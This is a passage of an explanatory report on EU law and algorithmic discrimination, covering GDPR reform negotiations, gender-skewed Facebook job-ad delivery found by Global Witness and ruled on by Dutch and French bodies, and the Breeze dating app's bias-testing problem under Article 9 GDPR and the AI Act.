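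The Commission replies that it wants to simplify the rules without lowering the level of protection. Business groups and some commentators think the GDPR needs more change, and criticised the Council, where the member states negotiate, for softening the proposal. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, a statement by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls this a step in entirely the wrong direction. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that the Council left too much to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

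The complaint about abuse has some basis. In a case that reached the Court of Justice, a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked for access to his data. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

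In March 2026 the Court held that even a person's first request can be abusive. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the organisation must show that the person was not trying to learn about the processing and check its lawfulness, but wanted to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim. A court may consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon they made the request and how they behaved. A public record of many similar requests followed by compensation claims can count against them.

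Unlike someone who manufactures a claim, a refused loan applicant gave their data because they needed a loan, and they want to know why they did not get it. Even if they later claim compensation for discrimination, they did not create the refusal. The ruling therefore gives companies a defence against manufactured claims without much risk to genuine applicants. It also weakens the case for the Commission's broader wording, since existing law can already deal with the most obvious abuse.

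### The negotiations up to December 2026

The Council moved away from the Commission's text early on. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a first compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. But its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, still included the Commission's view that a lender may automate a decision even if a human could take it. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but judges often use them to interpret a law.

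On access requests, the June draft was close to the *Brillen Rottler* ruling. Its recital required the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention and no longer referred to purposes other than data protection. However, it added requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure" to the examples of abuse. Someone who gathers evidence for a discrimination claim is using a court procedure rather than harming it, but a defendant could try to argue that a request made during a lawsuit was intended to harm it. A clear statement that people may use access requests to prepare legal claims would remove the doubt.

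The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and may have changed these details since June. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The most visible disputes were about cookies, the definition of personal data and the use of data to train AI, not explanations.

The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates them on privacy. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks between Parliament and the Council can begin only after Parliament has agreed its position. National leaders, however, had asked in March for an agreement by the end of 2026.

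The AI part of the package moved faster, and the Council of the EU was due to approve it on 29 June. The Commission had proposed it partly to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, which may also delay when people can rely on Article 86. The GDPR's rules on access and automated decisions have not changed, so in December 2026 a refused applicant can still ask for an explanation, and a lender that considers the request abusive must prove that it is.

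## Job adverts on Facebook: one complaint sent to both kinds of authority

Someone who never sees a job advert cannot ask for an explanation, as a refused loan applicant can, because they do not know what they missed. Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, therefore placed its own adverts on Facebook and recorded who saw them. Facebook showed some jobs almost entirely to men and others almost entirely to women.

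From 2021, the group complained about this to equality bodies and to data protection authorities. The Dutch and French equality bodies found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated. The British data protection authority did only preliminary work, and its French counterpart, CNIL, does not appear to have published a decision.

### How an advert for everyone reaches mostly men

An advertiser on Facebook first describes the audience it wants, for example all adults in the Netherlands. Usually far more people fit the description than the advertiser can afford to reach, so Meta's system chooses among them. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* calls this a second round of targeting, which the platform carries out without the advertiser's knowledge. The advertiser must also choose an objective. If it wants visits to its website, the system looks for people who are likely to click on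 the link.

Each time someone opens Facebook, adverts compete for space in an automatic auction. In simplified terms, an advert's bid is the price the advertiser will pay for a click multiplied by the probability that this person will click. Suppose a garage looking for a mechanic will pay 50 cents a click, and the system predicts from past clicks that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. The garage's bid is then 1 cent for a man and 0.5 cents for a woman. If the highest competing bid is 0.8 cents, Facebook shows the garage's advert to all of the men and none of the women.

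If equal numbers of men and women are online, women make up a third of the people who would have clicked, yet none of them sees the advert. Real auctions are less clear-cut, because predictions and competing bids vary from person to person, but they can enlarge a difference in the same way. The system also learns from its own results. Women who do not see the advert cannot click on it, so the new data contain little sign that women are interested. The system does not need to know anyone's sex for this to happen, because the pages a person likes may predict clicks almost as well.

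Prices can have the same effect. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias*, examined an advert for careers in science and technology that the advertiser explicitly wanted to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it because younger women are a sought-after audience and cost more to reach. In the garage example, women might be just as likely as men to click, but the garage would still lose the space on women's screens if cosmetics companies bid 1.2 cents for it. An audit that checked only the click predictions would not detect this effect of prices.

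### What Global Witness tested

The group became suspicious when it looked at an advert for jobs at Facebook itself. Only 3% of the people who had seen it were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's British users. But an outsider could not tell whether Facebook, as the employer, had asked for a younger audience or its delivery system had produced one.

Global Witness removed that uncertainty by placing the adverts itself. In 2021 it advertised four real jobs in the UK, with a gender-neutral picture, and asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the country. It chose link clicks as the objective. In 2022 and 2023 it repeated the test in the UK, France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. Global Witness published the British results, and the news site Ekklesia reported some of the later ones:

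| Job | Place and time | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK, 2021 | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK, 2021 | 95% women |
| Pilot | UK, 2021 | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK, 2021 | 77% women |
| Mechanic | Six countries, 2022–2023 | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries, 2022–2023 | 78.6% women |
| Receptionist | Netherlands, 2022–2023 | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands, 2022–2023 | 79% men |

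These are shares of the people who saw each advert, so a fair comparison must also account for how many men and women use Facebook. Global Witness said that women made up over 40% of users. Even if 60% of British users were men, a man would have been 16 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert and twice as likely to see the pilot advert. Almost any correction for the number of users would still leave a gap for the mechanic advert, but the result for the pilot advert depends more on getting that number right.

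A single advert may be weak evidence even if thousands of people saw it, because the system could have started showing it mostly to men after a few chance clicks and then kept doing so. The repetition across jobs and countries is more convincing, although Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, a page that reproduces a CNN report, notes exceptions in India and South Africa. AlgorithmWatch had earlier advertised six jobs in five European countries, targeting the adverts only by location. Its adverts used the masculine form of each job title and a picture related to the job, which could have influenced who clicked. Global Witness used a neutral picture, which avoided part of that problem.

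One objection is that more men than women want to be mechanics, and that Facebook is only showing people what interests them. Researchers at the University of Southern California tested this by advertising pairs of similar jobs. DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that one pair was for delivery work at Instacart, where most drivers are women, and at Domino's, where most are men. Facebook showed the Instacart advert mostly to women and the Domino's advert mostly to men, while LinkedIn showed the two to nearly the same proportion of women. The jobs require much the same skills, so differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain Facebook's result. Women may still have preferred Instacart for other reasons, but LinkedIn's result suggests that a platform does not have to divide its audience according to such preferences.

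### The Dutch ruling of February 2025

In June 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the equality body that had compared selection rates in the childcare affair. They alleged gender and age discrimination. On 18 February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender.

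Meta was not the employer, so the institute first had to decide whether equality law covered Meta's part in advertising the jobs. It concluded that offering job adverts on the platform is a "service", according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a statement by the complainants' law firm. This fits Gerards and Xenidis's suggestion that the EU directive's exclusion for the content of adverts need not cover their distribution. But the institute applied Dutch law, and its view does not bind the courts.

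The institute then used the test results to shift the burden of proof. Delivering adverts according to predicted clicks is a neutral practice, but the results supported a presumption that it put one sex at a disadvantage for certain jobs. Men were affected too, since they missed adverts for work as receptionists. Meta could hardly defend itself by showing that women and men saw the same number of job adverts overall, because a woman who wants to repair cars gains nothing from seeing more adverts for preschool teachers.

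Meta had to rebut the presumption but failed to. It acknowledged that the algorithm could use data on gender. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, it did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it had done so. Like Deliveroo in Bologna, Meta lost largely because it failed to produce evidence about its own system.

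By the time the complaints were filed, Meta had told Global Witness that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender and that its public Ad Library made the adverts transparent. This did not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. Monitoring would not have been difficult, because Meta already had the breakdown by sex that the institute expected it to examine. Global Witness had taken its figures from Facebook's Ads Manager, the tool that advertisers use.

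Meta's admission about gender data suggests that this may have been direct rather than indirect discrimination. If the system predicts fewer clicks from a woman because she is a woman, and withholds a job advert for that reason, the case resembles that of Svea, which awarded points based on sex. A finding of direct discrimination would have given Meta far less room to justify the practice. But Global Witness could show only who saw the adverts, not how much weight the system gave to sex. Indirect discrimination was therefore the safer claim, although it leaves Meta free to argue in a later case that its method is necessary.

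As in the childcare affair, the institute could not issue a binding order or award compensation. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the institute's view that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the system. A staff member at Bureau Clara Wichmann, quoted in HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, welcomed the procedure as an "accessible mechanism" for holding multinational companies accountable. It was accessible as a way to get a ruling, since the complainants did not have to find a woman who had missed a particular job. But they would still have to go to court to compel Meta to act.

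### The French decision of October 2025

Global Witness filed its French complaint together with women's rights organisations including Fondation des Femmes. The Defender of Rights issued its decision about 28 months later, on 10 October 2025. It too found indirect discrimination based on sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Reuters summarises the reasoning by saying that the system treats users differently because of their gender. That sounds closer to direct discrimination and shows how easily the two categories can be confused in a system of this kind.

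The Defender recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

The Defender's decisions are not binding, but it has more ways to follow them up than one might expect from the Dutch institute's lack of enforcement powers. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the Defender can obtain information from private companies. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Defender can instruct it to act by a set date and, if that fails too, publish a special report that names the company in France's official journal. Such a report is probably a mild threat to Meta, since the press has already covered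 the case worldwide.

The Defender's power to submit its analysis to a court may matter more. It used this power in 120 of the 268 decisions it issued in 2025. If a French user or organisation sued Meta over job adverts, the Defender could give the findings of its earlier investigation to the judge, who can issue orders that bind the company.

### What the British data protection authority did

Global Witness had first approached both kinds of authority in the UK. In September 2021 it sent a lawyer's analysis of the Equality Act to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body. It also sent the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) a data protection impact assessment, which AWO, a data rights law firm, had helped to write.

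Global Witness made the unusual choice of using an impact assessment. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data and cannot reduce the risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Global Witness presented itself as an advertiser in that position. It argued that it and Facebook would be jointly responsible for the processing, that the adverts would probably discriminate, and that it could not prevent this because Facebook alone controlled delivery. If the ICO had accepted the consultation, it would have had to advise by a deadline whether an employer could lawfully advertise this way.

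According to the ICO's *Global Witness Facebook Advertising DPIA Briefing Paper*, Global Witness argued in its complaint that processing which breaches the Equality Act is also unfair under data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority had reasoned similarly in the childcare affair. Global Witness also invoked Article 22, because a computer decides who hears about a job. This argument is weaker because missing one advert affects a person much less than having a loan refused, although a pattern that hides most openings in a trade might be significant.

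The ICO turned down the consultation within days. The rules cover processing that has not yet begun, and Global Witness had already run its test adverts in April. Officials told the ICO's press team that the submission was not a complaint, but the statement for journalists said only that the ICO would discuss the matter further with Global Witness. Officials passed the case to the team for high-priority inquiries, and the briefing paper described Facebook's targeting algorithm as a "gap in knowledge" for the office. In July 2023, the ICO said in reply to a freedom of information request that the matter had not gone further than a scoping exercise, in which staff considered whether to investigate (ICO, 2023). Only a month earlier, CNN had reported that both British complaints were still under investigation.

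The ICO was probably right about the consultation procedure. A complaint from a Facebook user would have been harder to set aside, since the authority must look into such complaints to an appropriate extent and tell the person the outcome. But Global Witness's choice of procedure explains only the first refusal. The ICO could have opened an investigation on its own initiative, as the Italian authority did with the delivery companies, and it needed no other country's permission because the UK had left the EU's system for sharing cases. It took the matter no further, even though the Dutch institute later found comparable results strong enough to require an answer from Meta.

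### Why the data complaints lead to Dublin

In 2023 Global Witness and its partners also complained to the French and Dutch data protection authorities, asking them to review whether Meta processes data transparently, lawfully and fairly (Global Witness, *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). Unlike the ICO, these authorities could not normally decide such a complaint alone.

Under the GDPR, a company that processes data across several member states has one main regulator, the lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. Meta's is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A French user can complain to CNIL, which remains the user's point of contact, but the Irish authority leads the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot settle a dispute, the European Data Protection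 Board decides it. Another authority can adopt temporary measures in its own country in an urgent case. There is also an exception for cases that substantially affect people in only one state, but a delivery system that Meta uses throughout the EU does not fit it well.

Equality law has no equivalent rule, as nothing in the directives transfers a case to the country where the company has its headquarters. The Dutch institute could therefore assess Meta Ireland under Dutch law, and the French Defender could do the same under French law, without asking an Irish authority.

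The national route was quicker here. The Dutch ruling took about 20 months and the French decision 28. The privacy group noyb complained in May 2018 about Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising, and the Irish authority circulated its draft decisions more than three years later. It adopted the final decisions at the end of 2022, after the European Data Protection Board had overruled part of its analysis. The comparison is rough, because a regulator that can impose large fines has to follow a more demanding procedure. The Irish result was also much stronger. Ireland fined Meta €390 million and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and those orders applied across the EU. The Dutch and French findings on job adverts each cover one country, and organisations in the other 25 member states would have to bring new cases.

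The lead authority rule limits what a referral between two national authorities can achieve. If a Finnish equality body finds that a lender based in Finland discriminates, it can pass the file to a data protection authority that can inspect the lender and issue orders. But if the French Defender of Rights passes its file on Meta to CNIL, CNIL generally has to send the case on to Ireland, despite the standing agreement between the two French authorities.

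A referral can still be useful if the equality body prepares it for the authority that will decide. The Irish investigators would need the test settings, the figures by sex and an explanation of why the result makes the processing unfair under the GDPR, because a finding that Meta breached French equality law would not by itself decide an Irish data protection case. If the Irish draft decision ignored discrimination, CNIL could use the same material to object, since an objection has to be relevant and reasoned and the Defender's findings could supply the reasons. Ireland's equality body could help too, although its Dutch and French counterparts did the work on this case.

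Claimants can avoid the Irish data regulator by going to court, because the GDPR lets people sue in the country where they live. A Dutch foundation sued Meta in 2019, and JOLT Digest's *Amsterdam Court Rules Facebook Ireland Unlawfully Processed Dutch Users' Data* reports that the court found no legal grounds for processing Dutch users' data to show them targeted adverts. A court hearing a similar case about job adverts could also consider discrimination, with the institute's ruling as evidence. Suing would take money and time, but it would avoid splitting the dispute between an equality body that cannot issue orders and a data regulator in another country.

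In response to complaints about delay, the EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that sets deadlines for cross-border data protection investigations. The regulation applies from 2027 and leaves the lead authority in charge.

### Meta's American settlement and its system in Europe

In the United States, Meta has already changed how it delivers such adverts. The Department of Justice sued it under the Fair Housing Act for discrimination in housing adverts, and they settled in June 2022. Under the settlement in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find certain audiences, and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. More importantly, Meta had to build a new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System.

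The system compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 300 of the first 1,000 viewers, the system adjusts the bidding to speed up delivery to women or slow it down for men. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system monitors sex and race, and later also age, but is designed not to rely explicitly on these characteristics when it chooses a bid. The work adds that, if the system succeeds, the result is the same as if it had used them directly. Meta also applies the system to American job and credit adverts, which the housing settlement did not cover.

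The system compares the advert's actual audience with the eligible audience, so it cannot correct a skew that the advertiser introduces when selecting who is eligible. If an employer could select only men, showing the advert only to men would count as a perfect match. A platform therefore needs both to restrict what advertisers can select and to control how its own system delivers adverts.

A federal court supervised the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives 27 June 2026 as the end of that supervision, so unless the court extended it, the court has not supervised Meta under the settlement since then.

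In Europe, the only known changes are to what advertisers can select. In 2021 Facebook still approved British job adverts that Global Witness had set up to exclude women or people over 55. The group withdrew them before anyone saw them. Meta has since restricted such targeting in more than 40 European countries, according to Dotto. But the French and Dutch tests found a skew in who saw the adverts even though they did not target by sex. When the Dutch institute ruled in February 2025, Meta had changed how it delivered job adverts in the United States but not worldwide, according to the American television station KVIA's version of the CNN story.

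The Defender's three-month deadline passed in January 2026, and it is unclear what, if anything, Meta reported. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that European job adverts go through a system like the American one.

The American system also weakens any argument that Meta's European method is necessary, since it suggests that a less discriminatory method is technically possible. Meta could reply that the American system makes adverts less efficient, but it would then have to show by how much. Article 9 of the GDPR does not stop Meta from measuring how unevenly it shows job adverts to men and women. Checking whether Facebook also hides jobs from an ethnic minority would be harder, since Meta would need to know or estimate its users' ethnic origin.

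## A dating app and the problem of testing for bias with sensitive data

Breeze, a Dutch dating app, ran into the same problem when it tried to check its algorithm. In 2023 it suspected that the algorithm put users with darker skin or a non-Dutch background at a disadvantage. But it had never asked users about their ethnicity and had no good way to start doing so under the GDPR. Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the equality body that later ruled against Meta. The institute told Breeze to prevent the discrimination, but Breeze still had no data to measure it with.

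### How past likes affect later suggestions

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes Breeze, a dating app that had about 30,000 monthly users and showed each of them only a handful of profiles a day. If two users liked each other, Breeze charged them and arranged a date without any chat beforehand. Unlike users of many other apps, Breeze users could not keep rejecting suggestions until they found someone they liked, so the algorithm had a large influence on whom they met.

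The algorithm used two people's profile texts and earlier likes to estimate how likely they were to match. It had no data on ethnicity and no access to photos. But likes reflect users' preferences. Most Breeze users had light skin, and research in the United States and Europe suggests that many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity.

Suppose 80% of an app's users have light skin, and everyone likes 11% of the profiles of people with their own skin colour and 6% of the others. Because most viewers have light skin, on average 10% of viewers like a light-skinned user's profile and 7% like a dark-skinned user's. If the app shows each profile 1,000 times, the light-skinned user gets 100 likes and the dark-skinned user gets 70. If it shows profiles in proportion to their popularity, the light-skinned user's profile still appears 1,000 times, but the dark-skinned user's appears only 700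 times and gets 49 likes. Users' preferences account for 30 of the 51 missing likes and the algorithm for the other 21.

Recommendation systems often show popular items more than their popularity warrants, which computer scientists call popularity bias. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it plausible that Breeze's algorithm did this too. A system with enough data on each user's taste could reduce the gap by showing dark-skinned users to the people most likely to like them. Collecting that data takes time, though, and Breeze explains that new members mostly see profiles that are generally popular with other users.

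### What the institute decided

Breeze became suspicious because some users had complained in a survey that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity, and because the company's own check suggested that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often. Thomas Crul, a data analyst at Breeze, wrote on LinkedIn that the algorithm might reinforce "human prejudices", according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*. Breeze asked the institute whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could go in improving dark-skinned users' chances.

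In its non-binding ruling of 6 September 2023, the institute treated matching as a service, so Dutch equality law applied. The institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data indicating ethnicity. It accepted Breeze's account that the algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, and classified this as indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification, so the institute said Breeze had to remove the effect or prevent it in future.

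The institute also said that users may choose their dates by ethnicity but that Breeze may not amplify these preferences. It is unclear whether an app may reproduce them without amplifying them. In the example above, showing profiles in proportion to their popularity reproduces the preferences if one counts appearances (700 against 1,000), but amplifies them if one counts likes (49 against 100).

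The institute's answer to Breeze's second question is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other companies. It said that repairing the algorithm does not count as positive discrimination, because a repair gives dark-skinned users a more equal position rather than a privileged one. Dutch law allows positive discrimination, meaning preferential treatment of a disadvantaged group, only within limits. In 2019, for example, the institute found that Eindhoven University of Technology went too far when it reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a time. Without the Breeze ruling, a company might fear that repairing a biased algorithm would itself be unlawful.

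The ruling is weak evidence that Breeze discriminated. Breeze had asked for advice, so nobody disputed its assumptions, and the institute had no statistics to test them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that Breeze might have been able to justify the algorithm. Helping people find a date is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm presumably produces more matches than random suggestions would. It would be harder to show that no workable alternative was less harmful to dark-skinned users.

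A month later, the institute ruled on a complaint by a dark-skinned student who said that online exam software had not properly recognised her face. The university won because it proved that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. Breeze had no comparable evidence, so it could not tell whether its suspicion was correct.

### What Breeze would have to measure

Breeze would first have to decide what to compare. Privacy-Web's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) advises organisations to start by asking which outcomes matter and what counts as a disadvantage in their case. A dating app could count profile appearances, likes, matches or actual dates. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) examined for the institute how much sense it makes to use such numerical methods to measure and prevent discrimination.

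De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider several measures of fairness, and the same app can pass one and fail another. Demographic parity requires the app to show the average profile in each group equally often. An app that shows the average dark-skinned user's profile 700 times and the average light-skinned user's profile 1,000 times fails this test. The measure is simple and seems suited to dating, but enforcing it could make users in general wait longer for a match.

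Conditional demographic parity compares only users who are alike in some respect, such as how active they are. People who have found a partner and left are no longer shown in the app, and this method avoids counting that as a disadvantage. But people the app rarely shows may lose interest and become less active, and comparing them only with other less active users would then hide the harm.

A third measure, equity, requires the app to show each group in proportion to its merit. If merit means popularity, the app with 700 and 1,000 showings passes. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider equity less suitable for dating, because it implies that some ethnic groups have more merit than others.

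### The exceptions in Article 9

All three measures require Breeze to know which group each user belongs to. Ethnic origin, unlike sex, is special category data, so Breeze needs an exception in Article 9 to compare ethnic groups.

Breeze could ask its users for explicit consent. Some would refuse, and Breeze could not tell whether those who agreed were typical of the rest. Consent given to a bank or an employer may not be valid, because applicants may feel they cannot safely say no.

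Article 9 also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing discrimination is such a reason, but an EU or national law must also provide for the processing, be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, knew of no such national law in Europe for bias testing.

The exception for statistics also requires a basis in EU or national law. Under the GDPR's recitals, organisations should not use the results of statistical processing for decisions about particular people. A table of average showings by ethnic group would respect that limit, but using each person's ethnicity to correct the ranking would not fit it well.

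The institute had told Breeze to prevent ethnic discrimination, but the GDPR blocked the most direct way of checking whether it had succeeded. A year after the ruling, Crul (2024) described the company's attempts to audit the system "without violating privacy legislation" in a conference talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*.

### Article 10(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 created the kind of EU law that Article 9 requires. Under Article 10 of the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them or market them under their own name) must examine their training and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. Article 10(5) allowed providers to process special category data for this purpose to the extent "strictly necessary".

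According to van Bekkum, the Court of Justice sets a demanding standard for strict necessity. The organisation must define its aim precisely, and the processing must be the least intrusive way to achieve it. The provider of a credit-scoring system would have to specify which difference between which groups it wanted to examine, and use a sample if that was enough. Meeting this standard is difficult because the act does not define bias, and methods for preventing discrimination are still immature.

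The provider also had to meet six conditions:

| Condition in Article 10(5) | What the provider had to do | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No adequate alternative | Show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data, would not work | Making realistic synthetic data requires a sample of real data |
| (b) Limits on reuse | Use technical limits, strong security and pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes | The provider may still be able to link the codes to people |
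| (c) Controlled access | Admit only authorised people bound by confidentiality, and document access | In a small company, the same few people may build and test the system |
| (d) No access for other parties | Keep the sensitive data from everyone else | Outsiders may be unable to check the test |
| (e) Deletion | Delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A self-learning system may become biased again |
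| (f) Written reasons | Record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | There is little guidance on what is enough |

Condition (e) might also destroy evidence that a later claimant needs. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping the totals for each group, which normally do not identify anyone.

Article 10(5) left out many organisations with good reason to test for bias. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a bank that had bought a scoring system could not rely on it. It also did not cover systems outside the high-risk list, such as dating apps. Simple rule-based software might not count as AI. Van Bekkum also thinks the article covered only biases in the data sets used for development. On that reading, it would not cover a bias that arises in use, for example because most of an app's members belong to one ethnic group.

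The position of equality bodies is less clear. An equality body that tests someone else's system is neither its provider nor its deployer, so it needs its own powers under national law, like those the Dutch institute used in the childcare affair. A provider might also cite condition (d) to refuse to hand over the sensitive data from its own test. An equality body with a statutory right to demand information should have the stronger argument, but one that can only request it may receive only totals.

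### The wider exception adopted in 2026

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and relaxing the test from strict necessity to ordinary necessity. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council accepted the wider scope but restored strict necessity.

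The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. It deletes Article 10(5) and moves the exception to a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process special category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. One example in the recitals is a tool that scores applications for public permits.

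De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2025 that the AI Act's exception could not help dating apps, which was correct at the time. Breeze can now probably use it, because its system uses machine learning and EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in services. Meta could probably also use it to check whether Facebook hides job adverts from an ethnic minority. Organisations whose software is too simple to count as AI, perhaps including Svea and DUO, still cannot use the exception.

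The permission to test for bias came before the duty to do so. The regulation postponed the duty to examine data for bias, along with the other main rules for listed high-risk systems such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. For other systems, Article 4a expressly creates no duty to test, so the AI Act allows Breeze to look for ethnic bias but does not require it to.

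Companies that expect complaints have a good reason to test for bias, though some might avoid it because a test could produce evidence against them. Equality law prohibits discriminatory effects whether or not the company has measured them. Meta and Deliveroo both lost partly because they could not or would not show how their systems worked, and the Dutch university won because it could.

### Arguments for and against collecting the data

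The argument for an exception is that a company needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a feature is a proxy for ethnicity. Van Bekkum, drawing on a 2023 article written with Zuiderveen Borgesius, uses an example based on the student grant case. The agency's criteria in that case looked neutral until someone compared them with data on ethnicity.

One argument against an exception is that the data could leak. A dating app already stores which genders its members want to meet. If it also stored their ethnicity, a single breach could expose both. Van Bekkum points out that this risk grows the longer a provider keeps the data.

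Organisations may also misuse data that they hold for a good reason. The Dutch benefits office did this when it used nationality data to single out Ghanaian applicants. A company could collect data on ethnicity for a bias test and then use them to target adverts. Article 4a forbids this, and the written reasons it requires would help to expose the misuse, but only if the company is inspected.

Companies may also aim for a good score instead of a fair result. Breeze could show dark-skinned users as often as everyone else, but mostly to people who never like them. This would satisfy demographic parity without getting those users any more dates. For this reason, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not think it is entirely bad that companies lack data on ethnicity.

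These dangers depend a great deal on how a company collects the data. A permanent ethnicity field in every user's account is much riskier than a single test on a sample, after which the company deletes the answers and keeps only the totals. Parliament and the Council were right to restore the strict necessity requirement, because it should push companies towards the single test. Even with the exception, Breeze would still have to ask its users, who could refuse, or find the information another way.

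### Four ways to estimate the gap

Suppose a dating app has 2,000 dark-skinned and 8,000 light-skinned users. Each month it shows the average dark-skinned user's profile 70 times and the average light-skinned user's profile 100 times. The company does not know anyone's skin colour, and each method of estimating the gap gives a different result:

| Method | Showings in the first group | Showings in the comparison group | Gap |
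|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Asking for volunteers | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Estimating from names or photos | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| Comparing areas | 85 | 96 | 11 |

The first method relies on volunteers. Suppose 400 dark-skinned users answer the company's question, mostly people for whom the app works well. The app shows them 90 times a month and the other 1,600 dark-skinned users 65 times. The company would find a gap of 10 and might think it had little to fix. If unhappy users were more willing to answer, it would overestimate the gap instead. Without data on the people who did not answer, the company cannot tell whether its estimate is too low or too high.

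The company could also estimate skin colour with a program that analyses names or photos. Suppose the program correctly labels 80% of the dark-skinned users but also labels 10% of the light-skinned users as dark-skinned. The group labelled dark-skinned then contains 1,600 dark-skinned and 800 light-skinned users, which reduces the measured gap to 18. A statistician could correct for the errors if the error rates were known, but the company would need some accurate data to measure those rates.

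An estimate of a particular person's ethnicity is itself sensitive, so this method does not avoid Article 9. The method also gives the company a tool that it could use to discriminate. A company could test for discrimination with the combination of car, postcode and birth years that Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagined, but it could also use that combination to turn people away.

With aggregate figures, the company can test for bias without labelling individuals. Suppose half of the dark-skinned users live in an area with 2,000 users. The average profile appears 85 times in that area and 96 times elsewhere. If the company knows that dark-skinned people make up 50% of its users in that area and 12.5% elsewhere, it can calculate the true gap of 30 appearances between dark-skinned and other users, assuming that the app treats each group the same way in both places.

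But published figures describe residents, not the app's users. If the published shares are 40% and 10%, the same calculation gives a gap of 37.5. Van Bekkum rejects published postcode figures for the student grant example because they cover the general population and not just students with a grant.

A national statistics office can avoid that mistake by matching the organisation's files with official records and returning only totals, as it did in the student grant case. This is probably the best method for a public agency that holds reliable identity data. A dating app may know its users only by a first name, a date of birth and a phone number, so the office could fail to match many of them.

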